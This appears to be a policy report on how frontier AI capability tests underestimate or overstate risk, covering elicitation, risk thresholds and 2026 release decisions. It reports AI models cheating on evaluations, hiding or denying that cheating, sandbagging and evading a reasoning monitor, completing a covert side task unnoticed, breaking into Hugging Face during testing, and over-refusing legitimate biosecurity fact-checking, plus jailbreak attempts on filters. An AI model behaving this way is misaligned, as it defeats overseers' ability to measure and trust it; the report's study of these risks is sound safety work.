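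## Why tests can miss a capability

A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had too little time, poor tools or bad luck. For example, a model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has about a one in six chance of failing five times in a row. This is a problem for early warning because developers often use tests to show that a model is not yet dangerous, and failures are weak evidence of that.

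OpenAI therefore treats its results for Astra as a "lower bound", which others might exceed with better prompts, further training or different software. Testers use the term "under-elicitation" for a test's failure to bring out an ability that the model has. It has several common causes, each with a partial remedy.

### Too little computing

Testers usually limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model can process on each task. In the tests that AISI uses to track trends in hacking, the limit is 2.5 million. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

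A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack to take over a network, with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it. Even at 100 million, the highest limit AISI allowed, the newest models seemed likely to do better with more tokens.

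Tight limits on a model's inference budget used to do little harm. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with results from Irregular, explains that earlier models soon got stuck, so a larger budget mostly wasted money. Models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. A test that was adequate for one generation of models can therefore be inadequate for the next.

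AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. An attacker could easily afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Testers pay more because they have to run many tasks several times, and each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by only about as many percentage points as the last.

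The usual remedy is to test at several token budgets and see whether the score is still rising. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to up to 12 models on seven sets of tests. It counted a score as having levelled off if a tenfold increase in tokens raised it by less than one percentage point. By that standard, all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The test therefore hadn't found their limit, though the result doesn't show how good they could get.

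### Weak tools and prompts

A model needs suitable software to use a large budget. It can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so AISI gave the models it tested a tool that summarises their earlier work and lets them carry on. Without this tool, a model might fail a long attack because it lost track of what it had already tried.

Models also do better when they can retry with feedback. McFadyen and colleagues let models answer difficult academic questions repeatedly. Further attempts raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they didn't. Hackers often get this feedback because they can see whether an exploit works. A hacking test that allows only one attempt is therefore likely to underestimate what a model could do for them.

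*Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that on some tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model. When two companies publish different scores, part of the gap may therefore come from how hard each tried to elicit its model's capabilities.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring system noticing. The model's success rate was close to zero with the standard prompt but 9.2% with a prompt found by an automated search. Anthropic concluded that the original result underestimated the model's ability. Testers can reduce this problem by searching for better prompts and tools before they trust a low score, and by publishing what they tried.

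### Refusals and filters

A model that refuses a question can appear not to know the answer, so OpenAI adjusts its biology scores for refusals. Filters outside the model can hide even more of its capability. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 detect a hacking request in Anthropic's apps, they send it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking, even though it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. A government that tested only the public product would mostly measure the older model's hacking ability.

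Testers use a helpful-only model to avoid refusals, and they switch off any filters. Both require the developer's cooperation. AISI can switch off the filters because it is a trusted testing partner, but most outside researchers can't.

Making a model helpful-only by training away its refusals may also change it in other ways. On OpenAI's protein-function test, the helpful-only version of Astra scored lower than the ordinary one. If refusals are rare on a test, it makes sense to test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did.

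### Testing an earlier version

Outside testers often receive an unfinished model, which may be weaker than the one the company releases. For example, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed a cyber range that a later version completed.

Developers' own tests can also miss a capability if they use an earlier version of the model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier, helpful-only version in its expert biology tests, its uplift trials and its automated tests on known weapons. The company expected this version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to those of the final model, but it did not compare the two directly. The assumption is plausible because developers don't usually make large changes late in training, but Anthropic could have checked it fairly easily by giving both versions a set of harmless biology questions.

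The Frontier Model Forum's warning about half-trained models applies most to early tests, especially those run before fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model better at particular kinds of work. But waiting for the final version may leave little time to test it. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra.

The best compromise is probably to test early versions for advance warning, then repeat the most important tests on the final version. Anthropic partly does this by testing several versions during training, then basing its decision on the results for the release candidates and the trend across versions.

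### Improvements after release

Even a thorough test is limited to the tools and methods available at the time, so it would miss gains from later discoveries like the step-by-step prompting that improved GPT-3. Computing also tends to get cheaper, so AISI expects some abilities that are now too expensive for most people to become affordable. In one Epoch AI test, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, which would have taken a human engineer weeks. Few attackers would spend that much today, but more might if the price fell by 90%.

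Further training can also bring out abilities, though it doesn't always work well. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on examples of completing the side task unnoticed. This helped less than the improved prompt and made the model decline the task more often.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that the strongest reason to restrict access to a model is that its developer can't establish an upper limit on what other people will get out of it. A company can no longer watch what users do with a model after publishing its weights, so the paper recommends that developers of open-weight models test for dangerous capabilities before release. It also recommends allowing for a larger gap between the test results and the model's full ability, because other people can keep training an open-weight model for years.

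### Leaked answers and faulty marking

Some test faults make a model look more capable than it is. The model may have seen the answers in training, as Astra probably had for some of ExploitBench, or it may find them during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for cheating. In at least 0.3% of the records from one set of capture-the-flag tasks, the model succeeded by cheating, such as by looking up a solution online. The rate was at least 4.8% in an internal test on known software flaws, where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw and the automatic marking counted this as a success.

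These rates are low, but the true rates may be higher because the search may have missed some cheating. Attempts to cheat are more common. The Decoder reports that in AISI's hacking tests, the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. Hamin and Edelman recommend using AI tools to search the records, stating the rules clearly in each task, and closing loopholes in advance.

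A small clue can spoil a test without giving away the answer. In OpenAI's retired protein-binding test, exactly one of the five candidates worked, and OpenAI withheld this fact from the model. But a variable name in the test software included "single_true", and some versions of the model produced during training inferred from it that only one candidate worked.

If the model has to name the working candidate and no others, there are 31 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. The clue that only one candidate works raises this to 20%, which is two thirds of the 30% threshold, without any knowledge of biology.

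Astra scored 0%, so the clue didn't inflate its result. But a score lower than informed guessing would achieve is also hard to interpret, because Astra may have named several candidates each time, or none. In that case, the test partly measured how many candidates it chose to name. Replacing the test was better than renaming the variable.

Other faults make a model look less capable than it is, as the public grading software for SEC-bench Pro did. OpenAI also found that one of its older tests of AI research ability included problems that couldn't be solved under the test conditions. A model's score on such a test could level off well below 100% while its ability kept growing.

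### Measuring the wrong skill

A test can measure the wrong thing even if it has no leaks or marking errors. For example, the first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower range without getting past the office systems to the industrial equipment, so the result didn't show whether it could attack that equipment. A separate exercise that starts inside the industrial network would test this directly, and the full range would still show whether the model could reach that network.

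OpenAI's retired DNA design test had a similar weakness, because it could reward a model for imitating the AI models that marked it.

When a test measures the wrong ability, more computing and better prompts don't fix the error and can make it harder to notice. If a model gets the same low score at every computing budget, testers may become confident that it lacks a dangerous ability when they have only shown that it lacks a different one. The best protection is for experts on the threat to check whether someone could be dangerous without passing the test.

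### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of testing

A model that could tell it was being tested might also sandbag, which means hiding an ability so that it isn't restricted as a result. Testers might not find the ability even with more effort.

To test whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, OpenAI instructed both Astra and Sol to do so on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a system that monitored the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

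These results make the lack of detected sandbagging less reassuring for Astra than it would have been for Sol. They are not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted, because it was following instructions in these tests.

Anthropic looked for unprompted sandbagging. It had Mythos Preview examine 2,440 records of dangerous-capability tests on Mythos 5 and its helpful-only version, and researchers read the nine it flagged. They found nothing concerning from the final model. In six cases, the helpful-only version considered refusing a sensitive biology task but then made a real effort. In two, it indicated that it would not try as hard as it could. In the ninth, the model decided against an unfair shortcut.

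Anthropic thinks this reluctance had little effect on its conclusions, partly because several of its most important biology tests used harmless tasks, which give a model no such reason to hold back. This is a good reason to use harmless tasks in general. The review of the records is weaker evidence because it depends on a model revealing its intentions in what it writes, and Astra's results show that at least one model can avoid revealing them when told to.

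Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage. It concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its real inclinations, partly because of this awareness and partly because the testing period was short.

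A model's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of inclination than for tests of ability. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better, but this knowledge doesn't give it skills it lacks. In a test of ability, awareness lowers the score only if the model also has some reason to do badly. Testers could look for signs of this by comparing the model's scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on harmless tasks that need similar skills. A model that did much worse on the dangerous tasks would deserve a closer look, even if nothing in its reasoning suggested it was holding back.

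### How large is the gap?

Nobody can measure a model's full ability directly, so testers can only compare the results of a limited test with those of a better one. The difference can be large in hacking, where AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the best models' time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

The two figures differ by a factor of seven, or about 2.8 doublings. At AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, that is about 13 months of progress, so a government that relied on the lower figure would be about a year behind in its view of what the models could do. The conversion is rough because the doubling time itself comes from tests with the lower limit.

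In other areas, extra computing makes much less difference. McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling an already large computing budget on a software engineering test added only 0.3 percentage points. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens had almost no effect on a set of medical conversations, but raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points on very hard mathematics problems. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

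This suggests that limited computing may not make written biology questions understate a model's ability by much. Tasks in which an agent runs biological software could be more like hacking tasks. None of the seven sets of tests covered dangerous biology, so the size of the gap there is mostly unknown. Refusals can also greatly affect biology scores, as Astra's results on the tacit knowledge questions show.

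### Can testers try too hard?

If testers can blame a model's every failure on weak elicitation, no result will show that the model is safe. With unlimited money, expert hints and further training, they might get alarming results from almost any model, which would make those results useless as warnings. At the extreme, if a tester gives the model the answer, the test measures only the tester's knowledge.

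Extra computing doesn't seem to have this effect. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level before it had used 100 million tokens. Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so testing with more tokens tends to make the differences between them clearer. Expert hints are more of a problem, because it is hard to tell the model's contribution from the expert's. OpenAI avoided this problem in its tests on a real browser and operating system by forbidding its experts to suggest ideas.

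Testers can also set a limit based on the resources an attacker could have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that elicitation effort should reflect the resources of the attackers in its threat models. The assessment approves of the rule but recommends that the developer state what resources it assumes. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish results at high budgets, which show what well-funded attackers could do, from results at low budgets, which show what everyone else could do.

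Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% succeed, a success costs $200. If a larger budget raises the cost per attempt to $40 and the success rate to 30%, a success costs about $133. Beyond some point, the cost per success rises again because the extra money goes into attempts that would fail anyway.

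When the concern is criminals who want to make a profit, testers can sensibly stop at the budget with the lowest cost per success. But a state that badly wants to get into one particular network may be willing to pay many times that cost for a single success, so tests for the highest hacking thresholds should continue well past that budget.

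## How test results become a judgement of risk, and what research is missing

Testing a model produces scores, expert opinions and trial results, some of which usually conflict. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a formula for turning these into a risk rating. People weigh the evidence, so the rating depends partly on what they assume when the evidence is unclear.

### From many scores to one rating

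After adjusting for refusals, Astra was above the indicative threshold on three of the four biology tests for High and below it on all four for Critical, so OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI also considered experts' attempts to get harmful help from the model, tests by outside groups and earlier laboratory trials. It does not say how much weight it gave this evidence, or what it would have done if Astra had been above the High threshold on only two tests.

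OpenAI uses one risk rating for both biological and chemical weapons. It considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it concentrates on biology tests and uses them as indicators for both. A model that was unusually good at chemistry could therefore get too low a rating.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.1 was harder, because the evidence on CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, was mixed.

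| Evidence on Mythos 5.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Better than three quarters of 57 skilled human participants |
| Predicting which viral shells assemble properly | Better than a simple use of ESM-2, a specialised protein model |
| Biologists' ratings of uplift, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2: saves an expert meaningful time |
| Chemists' ratings of uplift | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist; one gave it 0 |
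| Experts' ratings of the attack scenarios they developed with it | Largely feasible |
| Exercise on a crop disease | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' work from specialists' |

Anthropic calls its two automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging the risk. A low score would be good evidence that a model is below CB-2, but a high score is only weak evidence that it has reached that level. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's thresholds for notable ability on both tests, so the tests could not rule out CB-2 and the experts had to decide.

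A rating of 4 would have meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert has yet given any model that rating. Anthropic also listed four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. The model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported papers' findings, and made plans that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2.

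### Who has to prove what

A company can treat a model as dangerous unless the evidence rules that out, or as safe until the evidence shows otherwise. Both rules give the same rating when the evidence is clear, but in biology it rarely is, so the rating often depends on which rule the company uses.

In 2025, both companies used the cautious rule for known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help. In July, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, a High rating in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

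The Active Site trial, which included Opus 4, doesn't show that these ratings were false alarms, because it could not rule out a doubling of beginners' success rate. Its results came out nine months after Opus 4. A company that had waited for them would have gone nine months without the extra protections and still wouldn't have known whether the ratings were right.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate research, including research on biosecurity. When Turner had AI agents check the facts in his 2026 review of biosecurity tests, nearly every model he tried refused some of the work because of the subject, and he ended up checking it by hand.

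Once safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to find out whether its model is dangerous. Anthropic says that in such cases it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. More than a year after releasing Opus 4, it still finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons.

For new weapons, the burden of proof tends to fall on showing that a model has crossed the threshold. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an essay about Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5, argues that this happens even when everyone acts in good faith. A company needs only one missing or uncertain step in the process of making a new weapon to say that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, but to say that it has, the company needs evidence about nearly the whole process, which nobody can ethically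 test.

Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses fits this description. The weaknesses seem real, and they matter for the kind of expertise CB-2 describes. But a later model could overcome three of the four and still fall below the threshold because of the remaining one.

The cautious rule can work for the highest thresholds, as it did for Astra in hacking, where OpenAI could test the model on real software. Biology has no equivalent test, so a company that insisted on ruling out the highest level there might never be able to do so.

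### An invented example of false alarms and misses

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a test result should change a tester's mind. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 180 of the 900 safe ones.

Of the 270 flagged models, 90 (33%) are dangerous, compared with 10 of the 730 unflagged models (about 1.4%). Most alarms are false even though the test is fairly good, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 33%.

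A second test of the same quality can help, depending on how the company combines the results and whether the tests make the same mistakes.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, out of 100 | Safe models flagged, out of 900 | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 10 | 180 | 33% |
| Two independent tests, either one raises the alarm | 1 | 324 | 23% |
| Two independent tests, both must agree | 19 | 36 | 69% |
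| Two tests that always make the same mistakes | 10 | 180 | 33% |

In the last row, the second test makes people more confident but catches no additional dangerous models. Real tests are usually somewhere in between. Suppose half of the ten misses come from a flaw that every test shares, such as too small a computing budget. Then a company could run 50 tests, treat a model as dangerous if any one of them flagged it, and still miss five dangerous models out of 100.

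Astra's three passes on the tests for High are weaker evidence than three independent warnings because all the tests are written questions, they cover overlapping skills, and OpenAI adjusted all of them for refusals in the same way. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos 5.1. The people who probed the model generally used an early helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than those of the final model. Several exercises could therefore have underestimated the final model for the same reason, which Anthropic says modestly reduces its confidence in the result.

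The example also shows why passing the test becomes less reassuring as models improve. If half of all models were dangerous, the same test would miss 50 of the 500 dangerous ones and correctly pass 400 of the 500 safe ones. A model that passed would then have an 11% chance of being dangerous, up from 1.4%.

Whether to restrict a model depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with restricting a safe one. With one test, the flagged models include two safe ones for every dangerous one. If restrictions fully prevent the harm, restricting all flagged models is worthwhile when a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. The unflagged models include 72 safe ones for every dangerous one, so restricting them too is worthwhile only when a miss is more than 72 times as bad.

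A pandemic could easily be more than 72 times as bad as withholding some biology answers from researchers. In that case the company should restrict every model whatever the test finds, so there is little point in running the test. With two independent tests, either of which can raise the alarm, a pandemic would have to be more than 576 times as bad to justify restricting every model regardless of the results. Better tests are valuable partly because they let a company relax its restrictions.

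Few companies say how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on the criterion for defining the maximum risk the company will accept, in terms of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Companies tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a risk rating was too lenient.

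### A proposed rule for uplift trials

Tr results are also hard to combine, because researchers disagree about who counts as a non-expert, what the comparison group may use and how large an effect matters. They can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model even when they agree on the facts. Gupta and colleagues propose a framework that requires testers to settle these questions in advance. They also cite a review of companies' reports on chemical and biological tests, which found that no report met all the criteria of a proposed reporting standard.

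For biology, the framework requires participants who have taken at least one college course in a relevant life science but haven't finished a degree in the field. The planned attack must aim for at least 100 casualties, and the plan must cover several stages, from getting resources to avoiding the defences.

Testers then assess whether the model materially improved the plans, how often experts rate its teaching as equal to a specialist's, how often it gives practical scientific instructions, and how likely experts think the plans are to succeed. The model counts as providing uplift only if it meets all four criteria.

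Judging a model by whether it materially improves plans would stop testers from treating fluent, expert-sounding answers as proof of danger. In the Amazon trial, the model met the criterion for expert-level instruction in all four areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but it materially improved only the radiological plans. A company that used expert-level instruction as its criterion would have raised an alarm in all four areas instead of one.

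Requiring a model to meet every criterion makes dangerous models more likely to be missed, just as requiring both tests to agree does in the invented example. One of the criteria is also very easy to meet, because its threshold was 70% and at least 96% of the AI-assisted plans in every area involved practical scientific instructions. The framework covers only people with little training, so it can't be used to assess CB-2.

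### Are the ratings just impressions?

Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a decision that is "a function of vibes". He thinks the decisions are mostly good, but Anthropic named no score that would have triggered CB-2, so nobody can tell how close Mythos 5.2 came to it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic set a threshold of 2 before its trials with experts, which would be reached if people with the model scored twice as high on their written protocols as people without it. Opus 4 reached 1.82 and its successor, Opus 4.5, reached 1.97. Anthropic described the case for ruling out CB-2 as "less clear" for Opus 4.5. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

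The main benefit of using a number is that outsiders could see the threshold approaching. But Opus 4.5's result of 1.97 is practically the same as the threshold of 2, and a slightly different group of participants could have put the model on the other side. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also notes that other researchers can't replicate the trials. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 to put less emphasis on determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

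People can still disagree about how to measure a numerical threshold, but they at least know what they are arguing about. Anthropic still uses one for AI research, where it looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress because of AI. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision there too, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

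There is still a good case for expert judgement. Anthropic points out that its automated tests are short and carefully selected, so they may miss both the risks from general improvements that make research more productive and the difficulty of using a model in real research. Experts noticed that Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and that some of its figures were guesses. A fixed score could easily have missed these problems. It could also go out of date, or a company could learn to keep its models just below it.

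There are so few experts that when two chemists consider a model comparable to a specialist and a third gives it 0, the rating depends heavily on whom the company invited. Anthropic could keep the expert judgement and still say in advance which results would change its conclusion. For example, before testing Mythos 5.2, it could have said that any of three results would lead to a CB-2 rating or an outside review: a feasibility score above 5 out of 10, a rating of 4 from two experts, or an estimated saving of more than 20 working days. These numbers are only illustrations, and Anthropic could still overrule them, but it would have to explain why.

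### The research that would help most

Evaluators ask for many kinds of research. The table ranks six by how much earlier or more certain each would probably make a warning. The ranking is a judgement, and the top two are close.

| Rank | Research | Earlier warning? | Surer warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thresholds fixed beforehand | Yes, almost at once | Somewhat |
| 2 | Laboratory studies of what test scores predict | Only indirectly | Yes, more than anything else in biology |
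| 3 | Tests that stay hard | Yes | Somewhat |
| 4 | Coverage of biological design tools | Yes, where there is often no warning now | Somewhat |
| 5 | Secure sharing of sensitive results | Hardly | Yes |
| 6 | Cyber ranges with active defenders | Hardly | Yes, for hacking |

**Thresholds fixed beforehand** come first because they need few resources and could use evidence that companies already collect. Gupta and colleagues' framework already requires them for uplift trials. The essay on intermediate warning levels suggests adding triggers below CB-2, based on things a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task or how often they have to correct the model. A missing step would then not justify inaction, because the trigger would not require the whole process. Researchers still need to work out which measures to use and where to set the triggers, which the essay leaves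 to people with more expertise.

Laboratory studies would show what the other biology results mean for real risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at eight companies and found that models had quickly reached near-maximum scores on the public biology tests the companies used, but that it was unclear what this implied about the real risk. Turner's review, which draws on hundreds of papers, is mostly about the same problem. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biology questions, also calls for rigorous laboratory checks.

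Some of this work has begun. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a laboratory test of whether models' scores at programming a laboratory robot carried over to actual work. The AI company Reflection is at an early stage of laboratory trials for its more capable models, but for its current model it has only a small trial of written plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the help beginners got from Beam with the help they got from Kimi K3, an existing model, and treats the result as one piece of evidence among several.

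More studies will help only if researchers can combine their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work. It recommends measuring separately how much a model helps people find information, plan, troubleshoot, do the physical work and recover from failure, and reporting the results for each kind of user. A state programme might gain proportionally less than a beginner, but a modest gain could matter more because the programme has the staff and equipment to use it.

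**Tests that stay hard** would help testers keep detecting dangerous capabilities as models improve. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a mathematical model to simulate what happens when tests fall behind. In one simulation, testers stop keeping up once models reach a certain level of ability, perhaps because they can't afford new tests, and from then on their tests have a detection rate of only 0.1. The chance of never noticing that a model had crossed the danger threshold was about 10% in the better of the two scenarios compared and 40% in the worse. These figures come from the paper's assumptions, not from real models, but the mechanism is plausible.

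*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic for apparently introducing no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. It calls for developers and outside groups to write tests for the steps that hold attackers back. It also estimates that the human participants in the RNA test had two to ten times the model's resources, so part of the remedy may be to give models more resources on existing tests. New tests are a lower priority than laboratory studies because a harder test will lead to the same arguments as the old one if nobody knows what its results mean.

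Some **biological design tools** may never be tested for dangerous abilities. A separate CSIS report, *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, treats these tools as a different threat from chatbots because they could help create more harmful or entirely new pathogens. Progress has been quick. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models of DNA to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. The work needed experts, specially trained models and a lot of laboratory screening, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

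Nobody could test every tool that universities publish. *BioTIER* describes an index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that rates tools by their abilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and maturity. An index like this could help a government institute decide which tools to test first. Testing these tools would be a higher priority if they could do more harm in the hands of people without a good laboratory.

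Sharing sensitive results securely would mostly make ratings more trustworthy. It would not bring warnings much sooner, and the extra review could delay them. The review of Mythos 5.1 found no sign that any outside group had checked Anthropic's evidence on CB-2, although outsiders had tested the model for other risks. It recommends that at least one independent assessor see all the unpublished data, question the company and publish a conclusion. An assessor who could read the experts' comments might find out why one chemist rated the model 0, which the published scores can't show. CSIS wants developers to disclose enough about their methods for an audit, without giving instructions that would help an attacker.

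**Cyber ranges with active defenders** would fill the largest gap in the hacking tests. Even Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, had no security team. CSIS wants Congress to pay for secure ranges, along with controlled biological facilities and access for independent evaluators. These ranges come last of the six only because the ranking is based on value for early warning. OpenAI has already rated Astra Critical, and a defended range would mainly show how much to worry about a model that has already triggered a warning. That could be the most useful result of the six for a hospital deciding whether to spend money on monitoring or on faster updates.

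## What happens after a warning

When tests show that an unreleased model is dangerous, the developer can still decide who gets it, in what form and when. Anthropic and OpenAI each faced that decision in 2026. Late that year, they also found a problem that withholding a model could not solve.

### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving Claude Mythos Preview to organisations whose software many people depend on. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

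The early findings explain the hurry. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

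Anthropic used the delay to work on safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous model. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Filters pass hacking requests, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

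The warning therefore changed the order in which people got the model, and the public still can't use its full hacking ability. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work.

### Astra gets 27 days

OpenAI moved faster. It made its first announcement on 7 August, confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

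Besides pausing some work, OpenAI began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and tests. The monitors read the model's reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt the model. OpenAI also promised to give outside testers recommended security controls, a sensible precaution after its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

The public version has similar monitors. If one stops a task in ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the action. In software that calls the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI also refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky. It expected these measures to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking.

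OpenAI acknowledges delaying parts of Astra's development and launch, but its announcements give no original launch date, so it is hard to tell how long the warning delayed the release. The warning's clearest effects were on the company's internal security and on who could use the most advanced hacking functions.

In biology, OpenAI warned the public earlier. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, it published the steps it was taking, about a month before it rated ChatGPT agent High. The public heard about Astra only when the model might already have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI could hardly have announced the results sooner, since they were only a few days old, but it could have published a plan for Critical models before it had such a model.

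### A weakness that no filter can fix

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

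Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the findings first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the government publicly urged a faster move to the new standards. The two companies brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

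With Mythos Preview and Astra, the developer could reduce the danger by controlling the model. When a model finds weaknesses in cryptography, controlling it only delays the danger, because another laboratory could find the same weaknesses with a different model or with good mathematicians. The main remedy is for everyone else to replace their cryptography, though this can't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

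Early detection worked well in one respect, because the companies were looking for the problem and found it before they released the models. But the warning will prevent harm only if thousands of organisations act on it, and most of them can't see the evidence.

### Who else tests, and with what access

AISI often gets more access than any other outside tester, including to unreleased models with their hacking safeguards turned off. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also tested US models with their safeguards disabled.

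Companies choose their other testers, such as Irregular, SecureBio and Apollo Research, and set the terms. Access can be brief. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra. Outside testers therefore reach their own conclusions, but usually on the company's schedule.

Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that date. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

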